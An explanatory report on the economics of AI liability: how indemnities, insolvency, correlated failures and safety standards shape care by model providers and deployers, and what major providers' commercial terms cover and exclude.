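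The result depends on how many customers the provider's care protects. If the same work protects ten times as many deployers, it costs $3,000 per deployer, and the provider takes care once it bears 6% of the loss. Both firms then take care if the provider bears between 6% and a third of the loss, and even the $100,000 cap is high enough to induce the provider to do so. The conflict is therefore greatest for work that benefits few customers, such as testing a model on the cancellation law of one small country, and smallest for general safety training.

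Repeat business can also make a provider careful without reducing the deployer's care. In Wehrt's model of repeated purchases, buyers bear their own losses and stop buying from a seller who disappoints them. Both sides come close to the ideal level of care without any warranty, as long as buyers discover defects quickly. Reputation is weaker protection against defects that take years to appear.

### Sellers who cannot pay

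A guarantee is worth no more than the assets behind it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of people and firms that cannot pay the damages they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as one of $30,000, since he cannot lose more than he has. He therefore takes too little care, and he may take up activities he would avoid if he had to pay for all the harm they cause.

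In the worked example, a provider with $500,000 in assets that promises full indemnity would save only $25,000 a year by taking care, so it takes none. The deployer takes none either. If it trusts the promise, it expects to lose nothing. If it knows the provider's finances, it expects to bear half the loss, but care still isn't worth the cost. The total cost rises to $100,000, which is higher than with no indemnity.

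Shavell found that the problem is less severe when an injurer owes damages only if it was careless, because taking care then removes its liability instead of only lowering the odds of paying. A contract can work the same way. Suppose the same provider promises to pay only if it skipped the agreed safety work. Skipping it now exposes the provider to at least $35,000 a year in expected payments, more than the $30,000 the work costs, so it does the work. The deployer then bears any loss that still occurs, so it takes care too. An arbitrator needs to examine the provider's records only after a failure, but those records must be good enough to prove what the provider did.

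Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the firm would never have borne. The law can require such firms to buy insurance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Insurers, like deployers, therefore need proof of the firm's care.

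How far this applies to AI depends on the firm and the size of the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, considered a liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay it easily, that OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors, and that startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay. Those judgments rest on the companies' finances in mid-2025, which have since changed greatly. The large providers could all pay an ordinary claim of $1,000,000. The smaller firms between provider and user are a greater concern. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes sellers of AI legal services as a classic case of firms that may be unable to pay a judgment, because many are young companies with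 limited funds. Many also limit their liability by contract.

### Disputes over cause

The worked example assumes that the provider pays whenever the product fails. In practice, a provider that has promised to cover faults in its model will ask whether the model caused the failure. Suppose the chatbot misstated a deadline after the agency had given it an outdated policy and a vague prompt. Each firm can plausibly blame the other, and the provider can no longer reproduce the answer if it has since replaced the model. In his model of AI safety investment, Tsoy assumes that providers are not liable for accidents because they do not fully control how customers use the AI.

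*Quality implications of warranties in a supply chain* found that a contract penalizing the supplier for failures in customers' hands produces the ideal quality only if the supplier does not pay for the manufacturer's own defects. Such a contract therefore requires someone to be able to trace each failure to its source. Penalties based on inspection avoid this problem because the inspector examines the component before the manufacturer works on it.

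Better records can help. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose insuring AI agents on the basis of detailed logs of what each agent did. Actions that an insurer can readily verify, such as a change to a database, would get ordinary cover. For claims about a model's output, which are harder to verify, they suggest that the customer may have to share the loss and accept a lower limit. Deployers whose main risk is a wrong answer would then have the weakest guarantee against that risk.

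### Failures that come all at once

A firm that guarantees many separate products can usually predict its total costs, because failures in one place offset good luck in another. When every customer relies on the same model, one faulty update can harm them all on the same day. Xu and colleagues express this in a formula. Let *q* be the chance of a shared failure, and let *D* be the difference between a customer's average loss in such an event and in normal times. As the number of customers grows, the variance of the average loss per customer falls only to

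*q* × (1 − *q*) × *D*².

If a shared failure has a 2% chance and adds $950,000 to each customer's loss, the standard deviation of the provider's loss stays near $133,000 per customer, no matter how many customers it has. Xu and colleagues conclude that such risks need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop.

Shared failures can also make a solvent provider judgment-proof. Suppose the provider in the worked example has 100 deployers and assets of $20 million, and fully indemnifies them all. If their failures are independent, it expects to pay for about ten a year without care. Care costs it $3 million and prevents five failures worth $5 million, so it takes care. If all 100 products fail together or not at all, the provider can lose at most its $20 million. Care then saves it $1 million a year on average and still costs $3 million, so it takes no care. Each deployer recovers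 only $200,000 after a failure.

Deployers could reduce this risk by using different providers, but perhaps by less than they expect. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more likely to err together than two weaker models from the same company. Whether this holds outside finance is unknown.

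### Buyers who never claim

A guarantee gives the seller a reason to take care only to the extent that buyers use it. *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* (Golding, 1982) supposes that half of buyers claim after a breakdown and half never do. A $1,000 warranty then gives the seller the same incentive as a $500 warranty that everyone uses. Buyers who never claim would prefer a good product without a warranty, but a seller who offers no warranty has no reason to build a good product. These buyers therefore buy the same product as everyone else and pay for cover they will not use. Many combinations of warranty and quality are stable, so buyers can no longer be sure of a product's quality from its warranty.

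Golding also let sellers decide how much time and trouble a claim takes, and found that sellers have no incentive to minimize it. An AI provider can similarly require prompt notice, complete logs and control of the legal defense. These requirements have legitimate purposes, but each also makes some claims fail.

In the worked example, a provider that gives a full indemnity stops taking care once it expects to pay for fewer than 60% of failures. Suppose deployers claim for 80% of failures and can prove the cause in 70% of those cases. The provider then pays for 56% of failures, so it takes no care. The deployer, which expects to recover more than half of its losses, takes no care either, and the total cost is $100,000, the same as under an even split.

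## Two economic models of safety spending by AI providers and their customers

The worked example of an indemnity left out the price of the AI model. A provider that expects to pay claims can charge more, and one that makes its model safer may be able to charge for that too. Two recent economic models include these payments between the firms. Their predictions differ on what happens when the law requires only deployers to be safe, and the reasons for the difference affect how much an audited standard for providers would achieve.

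### One provider and its competing customers

In Tsoy's model, one provider serves several competing deployers, like the travel agencies with their chatbots. The firms act in four stages.

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. The provider bargains with each deployer over the access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add.
4. The deployers compete, each choosing how much to sell.

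Every firm maximizes its own profit and knows what happened at the earlier stages. In the bargaining, the provider and each deployer divide the gain from their deal and take all the other deals as given, which economists call Nash-in-Nash bargaining. Only the deployers pay for accidents, through lost reputation or fines. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

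The table defines the symbols, including four used later, and gives invented values for an example in which 100 deployers each pay a flat fee.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Cost per unit with perfect safety training, including accidents that no training prevents | |
| *b* | Extra accident cost per unit when nobody has added any safety training | |
| *k* | Number of training examples the deployer adds | The deployer chooses |
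| *n* | Number of training examples the provider adds, plus one for the model's basic safety | The provider chooses |
| ρ | How well the provider's examples carry over to the deployer's task, between 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| β | How quickly accidents fall as training increases | 1 |
| *A* | Profit a deployer loses for each unit increase in *c* | *A* × *b* = $10 million a year |
| λ | What an example costs the deployer | $10 |
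| λₚ | What an example costs the provider | $1 |
| φ | The provider's share of the gain from each deal | 1/2 |

With ρ at 1/2, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of the deployer's.

A deployer adds training until the last example costs as much as it saves. The combined level of training, *k* + *n*^ρ, then reaches a target:

*k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

In the example, the target is 1,000 examples, the square root of $10,000,000/$10. At that level, accidents cost the deployer $10,000 a year, and another example would cost $10 but save slightly less than that. If the provider's training is worth 250 of the deployer's examples, the deployer adds 750. If it is worth 1,000 or more, the deployer adds none. The provider's work therefore replaces the deployer's one for one up to the target, and makes the product safer only beyond it.

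### Why the provider does too little and the deployers too much

The provider earns something from its safety training because a deployer that needs to add less will pay a higher fee. But with φ at 1/2, the fee rises by only half of what the deployer saves. The table compares the best amount of training for the provider with the best amount for all 101 firms together, given the deployers' target of 1,000.

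| | Best for the provider | Best for all the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Worth to each deployer, in its own examples | 250 | 500 |
| Cost to the provider | $62,500 | $250,000 |
| Total saved by deployers, before fees | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Rise in the provider's fees | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| Provider's gain | $62,500 | $0 |
| Gain for all the firms | $187,500 | $250,000 |

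Together, the deployers would be willing to pay for the extra training, but they don't end up paying for it when each bargains separately over fees. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The provider has already finished training when the bargaining starts, and each deployer benefits from training that the others pay for. A contract in which one deployer pays for proven care, as in the last section, has the same problem when the care helps 100 firms. The provider does even less training if deployers pay by the token (a small unit of text that language models process), because a per-token fee raises the deployer's cost for each sale and reduces its profit by more than the provider gains.

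In the example, the provider's underinvestment wastes money but does not make the products less safe, because the deployers make up the difference. If each customer has the same amount at stake, the provider needs 400 customers before it chooses enough training to reach the deployers' target. With 800 customers, it would bring every product to a level of about 1,260, and deployers would add nothing.

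Competition has the opposite effect on deployers. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. The deployer gains those sales, but the industry as a whole does not. In Tsoy's model, with ten deployers and products halfway between unrelated and identical, a cost saving is worth four times as much to one deployer as to the industry. If β is also 1, the deployers' target is twice the level that would maximize the industry's profit.

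This does not mean that the chatbots are too safe for travelers, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts what customers gain from buying the product but leaves out the harm they suffer in accidents. An appendix adds that harm, which usually raises the best level of safety spending. Including the harm can lower that level when training prevents little of it, because deployers with lower costs sell more and so cause more accidents.

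### Moving liability to the provider

In another appendix, Tsoy works out what happens when the provider is also liable for accidents, as it would be under an indemnity. He considers only deployers that pay by the token. The provider now has its own accident cost for each unit a deployer sells:

*a*ₚ + *b*ₚ / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Training reduces the part with *b*ₚ but cannot prevent the part *a*ₚ. Tsoy also merges the second and third stages, so each deployer negotiates its fee and its own safety training together. A provider that pays for accidents wants its customers to do at least some training.

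If the two firms only divide a cost that the deployer used to bear alone, every firm invests and earns what it did before, and only the fee rises. Suppose the provider agrees to pay half of a deployer's $10,000 a year in accident costs and raises the fee by $5,000. The two firms still want the amount of training that is best for them jointly, and that amount is the same because their joint cost of accidents has not changed. This is called pass-through, because the provider recovers its liability costs through higher prices. Economists have long made a similar argument about ordinary products, often citing Hamada (1976), *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*. If buyers know the risks, the price adjusts to whichever side is liable, but it may not if buyers misjudge the risks.

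*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* repeats the principle from the economics of accident law that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. Under Tsoy's assumptions, this advice would be unnecessary, because the firms reach the same level of safety wherever the liability falls.

New liability, such as a fine that nobody paid before, does change investment. The deployers' target now depends on the product

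(1 − *a* − *a*ₚ − *w*) × (*b* + *b*ₚ),

where 1 stands for the highest price any customer would pay and *w* is the provider's cost of running the model for each unit sold. The first factor determines how much the deployers sell, and the second how much harm training can prevent. Take a highest price of $100, costs *a* + *w* of $50 and a *b* of $1, so that the product is 50 before the new liability. With β at 1, the target rises and falls with the square root of the product.

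- **Avoidable harm.** A new liability of 44 cents per unit that training can reduce raises the product to 72 and the target by 20 percent.
- **Unavoidable harm.** A new liability of $18 per unit that training cannot reduce lowers the product to 32 and the target by 20 percent. Deployers sell less, so they gain less from making each sale safer.

A law that makes providers pay for unavoidable harm may still be worth having because it compensates the injured and reduces sales, which leads to fewer accidents.

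The neutrality result depends on a contract that fixes how much training the deployer does. If the contract could set only the fee, a deployer that bore half the accident costs would aim for a level of 707 instead of 1,000, and accidents would cost the two firms about $14,100 a year instead of $10,000. This is two-sided moral hazard again, and the parties can avoid it only if the provider can check what the deployer did.

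### A minimum standard for the provider

Tsoy models an audited standard as a rule that the provider must do at least a certain amount of safety training. The rule never lowers the combined level of training, but a moderate rule doesn't raise it either, because deployers still aim for the same target. In the first example, if the law required the provider to train on 250,000 examples, each deployer would cut its own from 750 to 500. The products would be as safe as before. The firms together would be $62,500 better off, although the provider would lose its whole gain.

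The minimum would have to exceed a million examples to make the products safer. With a minimum of 1.44 million, the combined level rises to 1,200 and each deployer's accident costs fall to about $8,300. The provider spends about $1.38 million more than it would have chosen and recovers only about $460,000 of that extra spending in fees. Tsoy warns that an overly strict rule could drive the provider out of the market.

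A minimum safety level for deployers works similarly. If it is below their target, nothing changes. If it is above, deployers add more training, and the provider does at least as much as before because each of its examples still saves deployers money.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak rule for deployers alone can do harm. In their model, a regulator may set a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer or both. The provider and one deployer first agree how to share the revenue. The provider then sets the product's safety level, which the deployer may raise. Revenue grows in proportion to the final level, and each firm's cost grows with the square of the safety it adds.

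The table applies their formulas to the simplest case, in which revenue equals the final safety level, each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the firms split the revenue evenly.

| Rule | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
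| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, a provider that did nothing would leave the final safety level at 0.25, because the deployer adds 0.25 whatever the provider does. With the second rule, the provider can do nothing and still receive half the revenue from a product with a safety level of 0.49, because the law forces the deployer to supply all of it. In this case any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect, so safety can fall by as much as a quarter. A minimum above 0.5 cannot lower safety as long as both firms stay in business.

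The even split simplifies the arithmetic, but the result does not depend on it. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split in which both firms get some revenue, some weak rule backfires. In their own worked case, the firms choose the split after learning of the rule. The provider takes about 88 percent of the revenue, the deployer just breaks even, and the final level is again 0.49.

Rules for both firms work better because they make each firm's promise believable. Suppose the firms agreed, without any law, to add 0.5 each. Once the provider had added its 0.5, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn 0.313 instead of 0.25, while the provider's profit would fall to 0.125. The provider can foresee this, so it would not add the 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

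Tsoy attributes the difference between the two models to the costs that Laufer and colleagues assume and to the fact that they don't model competition between deployers and bargaining in detail. Their model does include a bargain, but the firms make it before anyone invests.

- **How the deployer responds.** Tsoy's deployer aims for a fixed level and makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, so a minimum below that level has no effect. The deployer in the other model adds a fixed amount, so the same kind of minimum gives the provider a way to stop work.
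- **When the firms agree on payment.** Tsoy's provider does its training first and earns a higher fee for what the training saves each deployer. In the other model, the provider's share is already settled, so it earns the same from a safe product whoever made it safe.

The first assumption also determines the effect of an audited standard. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, a rule for the provider alone raises final safety by as much as it raises the provider's own work, whereas in Tsoy's model a moderate rule does not change final safety. Which model fits better probably depends on the risk. If a foundation model lacks training on cancellation terms, a travel agency can make up for it with its own data, as in Tsoy's model, but the agency cannot easily repair a weakness it does not know about.

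Neither model is a forecast. Laufer wrote in a 2026 Fast Company Middle East article, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, that their model does not measure any existing law or help policymakers choose among liability, audits and taxes.

### What the models assume away

Tsoy assumes that deployers are alike, that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, that accidents are small, and that the provider has no rivals. If deployers differ, the formulas change little, but the effect of a minimum standard depends on the deployer. If a bank's target is 1,000 and a small travel agency's is 200, a standard worth 500 to both makes the agency's chatbot safer but only saves the bank money.

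It is harder to defend Tsoy's assumption that an audit with large enough fines ensures compliance at a fixed administrative cost. The rule measures compliance by the number of training examples, and a real provider could reach that number with cheap examples that prevent few accidents. An auditor would have to judge the quality of the training or test its results, which costs more and could lead to mistakes.

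The formula covers frequent, modest errors that decline smoothly with more training, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. Liability would no longer be neutral if a disaster left the provider unable to pay the full damages, because many solvent deployers could together have paid more.

Tsoy argues that competition among providers would lower fees without changing safety spending, provided that deployers find it costly to switch. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on an economic model in which AI firms sacrifice safety to keep pace with their rivals. Tsoy's argument does not cover that pressure because his providers do not race to release models.

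The most important assumption for disclosure is that nobody hides anything. Tsoy's deployers know how much safety training the provider did when they bargain over the fee, and this is the only reason the provider profits from doing any. If they could not tell, the fee would not depend on the training, so the provider would do none. Deployers who understood this would each buy almost 1,000 examples. The products would be as safe as before, but the 101 firms would be $187,500 worse off. Deployers who wrongly believed that the provider had done its usual training would each buy only 750 examples, and their accident costs would rise by a third. The laboratory subjects who trusted silent senders too much made a similar mistake.

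Proof of the provider's training would restore the first outcome. The provider gains only $62,500 from being believed, so it would not pay more than that for an audit, although the audit is worth up to $187,500 to all the firms together. At prices between those figures, the provider will not buy the audit unless deployers share the cost or the law requires it. The provider would buy too little proof because the proof leads it to do work that mostly benefits its customers, whereas Jovanovic's sellers bought too much because their proof only sorted good products from bad ones.

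## What model providers' contracts cover and exclude

In Tsoy's basic model, only the deployers pay for accidents. The large model providers' standard contracts come close to that arrangement, except for intellectual property claims. Since late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to defend business customers accused of infringing copyright or other intellectual property by using their models, and to pay what the claim costs. For other kinds of harm, a customer can usually recover no more than a year's fees, and often nothing.

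### How the copyright indemnities began

In early 2023, most providers of generative AI disclaimed all responsibility for what their tools produced, according to the US law firm Proskauer. That September, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot AI assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement (Smith and Nowbar, 2023, *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*). Google made a similar promise on October 12. In November, OpenAI did the same, and Microsoft extended its promise to customers who build their own products on OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Anthropic published a similar promise on December 19.

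Smith and Nowbar wrote that some customers were worried about infringement claims, and that a company that charges for a product should treat legal trouble from its use as its own problem. Suggs and Venables (2023) wrote in *Shared fate* that Google's contracts already covered claims about training data, but that many customers had asked for an explicit promise. This evidence comes from the sellers and does not show how many sales the worry had prevented. Still, four such promises in less than four months suggest that buyers were comparing terms.

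No provider explained why it covered copyright and not, say, bad advice, but the economics of guarantees suggests some reasons. Only the provider knows which books and images it used for training, and customers can neither check nor change that list. A failure is easy to notice, though, because the customer receives a legal claim. Grossman expected sellers to offer guarantees in this situation. The providers were also facing lawsuits from authors and artists over training, so defending a customer would often mean repeating arguments they already had to make. But one ruling against those arguments could lead to claims against thousands of customers at once, so the promise is worth most from a firm with enough money to pay them.

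### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to companies that build on its Claude models. Anthropic defends customers against third-party claims that their paid use of the service, or an output from it, violates an intellectual property right, and it pays any court award or any settlement it agrees to. This expressly includes claims about the data Anthropic used for training.

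In return, the customer must indemnify and defend Anthropic against claims related to data that it or its users put into the model, or to use that breaks Anthropic's rules. Those rules include the Usage Policy, which requires human oversight when legal advice reaches consumers. If the travel agency let its chatbot give such advice unsupervised, and a traveler sued Anthropic over it, the agency would probably have to pay for Anthropic's defense and any judgment.

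Neither side has to indemnify the other to the extent that a claim arises from the other's fraud, willful misconduct, lawbreaking or breach of the agreement. Anthropic also excludes claims to the extent that they arise from:

- changes the customer made to the service or its outputs
- the combination of either with technology or content from elsewhere
- the customer's own inputs or data
- uses that the customer knew, or should have known, would infringe someone's rights
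- the use of a patented invention that appears in an output
- trademark violations from using an output in trade.

The exclusion for combinations matters most to deployers, because their products combine the model with other material. The words "to the extent" limit the exclusion. Suppose the agency's chatbot repeats pages of a copyrighted guidebook. The agency is responsible for the claim if it loaded the guidebook into the chatbot, and Anthropic is responsible if the model learned the text in training. If both happened, the two firms would have a dispute over cause, as also happens with ordinary warranties, and would settle it from whatever records they had kept.

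Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must judge whether the outputs suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. It must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them, even when the product is a chatbot meant to answer travelers' questions.

Outside the indemnities, neither side can owe the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither can recover lost profits or other indirect losses. These limits apply even to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law permits. The indemnities have no cap for either side.

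### OpenAI's six exclusions

OpenAI's *Service terms*, in the version of November 13, 2026, cover claims that a customer's use or distribution of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The promise does not apply in six situations:

1. The customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe.
2. They disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature.
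3. Someone modified or transformed the output, or used it in combination with products or services from outside OpenAI.
4. The customer or its users had no right to use the input or the fine-tuning files that produced the output.
5. The claim concerns trademarks, and arises from use of the output in trade.
6. The output comes from a third party's content.

OpenAI's third exclusion is broader than Anthropic's because it lacks the phrase "to the extent". Read literally, it could mean that a deployer loses the whole indemnity by placing an output in its own software, even if the software had nothing to do with the infringement. An arbitrator might well reject that reading, since it would leave few deployers with any cover, but a deployer that depends on the indemnity has reason to ask OpenAI for clearer wording.

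OpenAI has also changed its wording on training data. An older version of its *Business Terms* expressly covered claims that the data used to train its models infringed someone's rights. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, since replaced, covered claims that "the Services infringe" such rights and did not mention training data. The newer wording may mean the same thing, but it is less clear about whether claims over training data are covered.

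Products still in testing get no indemnity. OpenAI excludes alpha, preview, early-access and beta services, as well as a tool that creates synthetic voices from text. Google excludes pre-release products in Workspace, its office suite, and limits its liability for them to $25,000 or the ordinary cap, whichever is less. Microsoft supplies its previews "with all faults". A deployer that adopts a new feature early therefore has the weakest protection when the provider has the least experience with it.

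OpenAI has promised more than Anthropic in one respect. In the May 2025 agreement, it warranted that its services would conform in all material respects to its documentation, which it defined to include whatever it makes publicly available. A customer could argue that this includes a published safety report, although no such case is known and the liability cap would apply. This kind of warranty connects contractual liability with disclosure, because a provider can be in breach if its services don't match what it publishes. It may also lead a cautious provider to publish less.

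### Google's and Microsoft's conditions

Google makes one promise about training data and another about output. In the Workspace terms of October 12, 2026, the promise about output does not apply if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe
- disregarded or disabled filters, source citations or similar tools
- kept using the output after the rights holder complained
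- faces a trademark claim because it used the output in trade.

None of these conditions applies to the promise about training data, though the general exclusions in Google's Workspace agreement still do. This division follows the logic of two-sided moral hazard. Customers cannot affect how Google trained its model, so a full guarantee cannot make them careless about it. Because they can prevent some infringing output, Google makes its cover for output depend on their conduct.

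Google Cloud's output indemnity covers only paid use of products on a list it publishes, and the only foundation models on that list are Google's own. Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models, but a deployer that uses one needs an indemnity from the company that made it. According to a copy of the cloud terms in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the indemnity also covers Google's models after a customer has fine-tuned them, provided the customer had the rights to the data it used.

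Microsoft has the most detailed conditions. Customers of its Azure service who control their own safety settings must meet the requirements in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The customer's standing instructions to the model must tell it to avoid copyright infringement. For open-ended writing tools, the customer must turn on one filter that blocks protected text and another that blocks attempts to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. For code, the customer may let the filter label protected material instead of blocking it, but must then comply with the cited license. The customer must also test its product for reproduced content, fix any significant problem, keep the test report, and give it to Microsoft if a claim arises. When Microsoft adds a requirement for an existing product, customers have six months to comply.

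A contract like this can make both firms careful. In the worked example, where a failure costs $1,000,000, suppose the provider pays for every failure if the deployer can prove that it spent its $20,000 on care, and for none if it cannot. A deployer that skipped this care would expect to lose at least $50,000 a year, so it spends the $20,000. The provider then expects to pay for every remaining failure, so it spends its $30,000 on care too. The total is $70,000 plus the cost of proof, which matches the best contract in that example. The deployer has to produce proof only after a claim, which keeps that cost down. The result depends on whether the required steps prevent infringement, and Microsoft publishes no figures on that. Microsoft applies this contract only to intellectual property.

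| Provider | Claims about training data | What the customer must do to keep its cover for output | Usual limit on other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Expressly covered | Follow the terms, including the Usage Policy | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | Named in older terms but not in the May 2025 agreement | Use the relevant filters, citations and safety features | 12 months' fees |
| Google (Workspace) | Covered by a separate promise | Leave the filters on and stop using an output after a complaint | 12 months' fees |
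| Microsoft (Azure) | Not mentioned in the required mitigations | Turn on filters, add an anti-infringement instruction, and test and keep a report | 12 months' fees for subscriptions |

The figure for Microsoft comes from a 2024 copy of its customer agreement on Law Insider.

### Two claims for $2 million

Suppose a deployer pays a provider $100,000 a year, and a court orders the deployer to pay a third party $2 million. The table shows how much the deployer could recover from the provider under terms like Anthropic's.

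| The judgment against the deployer | Recovered from the provider | Left with the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright, with all conditions met | $2,000,000, and the provider runs and pays for the defense | $0 |
| Copyright, where an exclusion applies to the whole claim | Probably $0 | $2,000,000 and legal costs |
| Personal injury | Between $0 and $100,000 | At least $1,900,000 and legal costs |

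In the copyright case, the provider pays 20 times its annual fee. If an exclusion applies, the deployer has little other protection, because the provider also disclaims any warranty that its service does not infringe.

In the injury case, the deployer has no indemnity, so it has to show that the provider breached the contract or was negligent. The "as is" clause leaves few promises to breach. An arbitrator might also treat the money the deployer paid to the injured person as an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether. Even if the deployer wins on both points, the cap limits its recovery to $100,000, which is 5 percent of the judgment. The provider in the worked example began to take care only at a far larger share.

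Exceptions to the cap differ by provider. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), a record on a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from the January 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement. The clause lifts the cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct, so a deployer that could prove either might recover the full $2 million. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, although the law may impose one, and some statutes void terms of this kind.

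The result can be worse for the deployer if the injured person sues the provider instead. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to indemnify OpenAI, without a cap, against claims related to their applications, regardless of whose mistake caused the harm. Read literally, it would require a deployer to pay the whole $2 million for a chatbot that failed because of a flaw in OpenAI's model. Where the European directive on defective products lets an injured person collect from either firm, a clause like this could decide which of them pays in the end.

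### Harm beyond intellectual property

As of late 2026, none of the four providers' published promises covers injury, financial loss, discrimination or bad advice. A large customer may negotiate better terms in private, but a small company that clicks "I agree" gets the standard terms. Some firms buy insurance for what the contract excludes.

The recent changes to those terms concern AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI added terms on September 30, 2026 for its agents, which it calls dots. Customers are responsible for their agents' actions, the content the agents share and the purchases they make. Customers must also give the agents clear instructions, set limits and review what they do.

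Google's Workspace terms make the customer "solely responsible" for anything an agent does or fails to do, and for any liability that results from switching off a safeguard that asks a person to confirm an action. Google also specifies that an agent's actions are not "Generated Output", so the indemnity for output does not cover them. If a customer creates an agent by customizing the instructions in one of Google's tools, Google withdraws its indemnities for claims that arise from using it, and writing instructions is most of what many deployers do.

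If the travel agency's chatbot copies a paragraph from a guidebook, the provider may pay for the lawsuit, but if the chatbot cancels 500 bookings by mistake, the agency bears any loss beyond what it could recover under the cap.

Microsoft may have reduced its cover for custom products as well. SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reported that in June 2026 Microsoft silently removed Copilot Studio, its tool for building custom assistants, from its copyright promise. A deployer that checked its cover when it signed up could therefore be wrong about it a year later. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI promised not to materially reduce its output indemnity without the customer's written consent. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively.

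### How common these terms are

The four largest providers are not typical of companies that sell AI products. The most widely quoted figures on AI vendors' contracts date from March 2025 and come from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, by way of CodeX, Stanford University's center for legal informatics. According to this data, 33 percent of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, 88 percent cap their own liability, and 17 percent of contracts include a warranty that the product will match its documentation.

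These figures are quoted without the number of contracts behind them or an explanation of how TermScout chose those contracts. They roughly indicate what a buyer will find, but they cannot support claims about all vendors or comparisons between years. The term "AI vendor" is also broad, since many vendors are themselves deployers, like the specialist firm that sells chatbots to travel agencies.

A provider's indemnity protects only its direct customer, so the 33 percent figure matters for longer supply chains if it is even roughly right. Anthropic covers the customer and its personnel, successors and assigns, but not the companies that buy from the customer. If an agency buys its chatbot from a specialist that uses Claude, Anthropic would defend the specialist. The agency has a similar right only if the specialist has promised one, and by these figures two in three vendors have not.

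ConductAtlas classifies 281 of the 343 platforms it monitors as having the same type of clause as OpenAI's exceptions to its liability cap. However, its examples of that type include broad disclaimers from the retailer Target and the telehealth company Teladoc, which are not exceptions to a cap. The count is therefore evidence that terms limiting liability are common across online companies, but not that most companies exempt their indemnities from the cap.

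### Whether the indemnities changed anyone's behavior

The clearest change for customers is that, since the autumn of 2023, leaving Microsoft's copyright filter off has put Microsoft's protection at risk, in addition to the existing risk of a lawsuit. Smith and Nowbar wrote that this was deliberate, "creating incentives for everyone to better respect copyright concerns". It is unknown how many customers turned on filters as a result.

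It is harder to tell whether the indemnities made providers more careful. In November 2023, Microsoft extended its indemnity to Azure and previewed a new filter for copyrighted text, which it made a condition of cover from December 1. *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety* (Shao, 2024), which announced the full release, describes the filter as a response to customers' fear of infringement claims. Having to pay for those claims would give Microsoft a good reason to build such a filter, but so would wanting to reassure buyers. Microsoft had also built filters into its Copilots before it offered any indemnity. The timing is therefore consistent with the indemnity having had an effect, but doesn't establish that it did.

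The evidence that indemnities lead providers to license data is weaker still. OpenAI licensed news articles from the Associated Press in July 2023, four months before it announced its indemnity. Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, largely on stock pictures it had the right to use, then offered business customers an indemnity in June 2023. In both cases the licensing came first, so the indemnity cannot have caused it, although a plan to offer one may have influenced Adobe's choice of data. Adobe's promise looks like a warranty in Spence's model, where the seller with the lower risk can afford to guarantee more.

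Anthropic's settlement with authors is the largest known payment over training data, but it did not arise from an indemnity. Authors sued Anthropic directly in *Bartz v. Anthropic* for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

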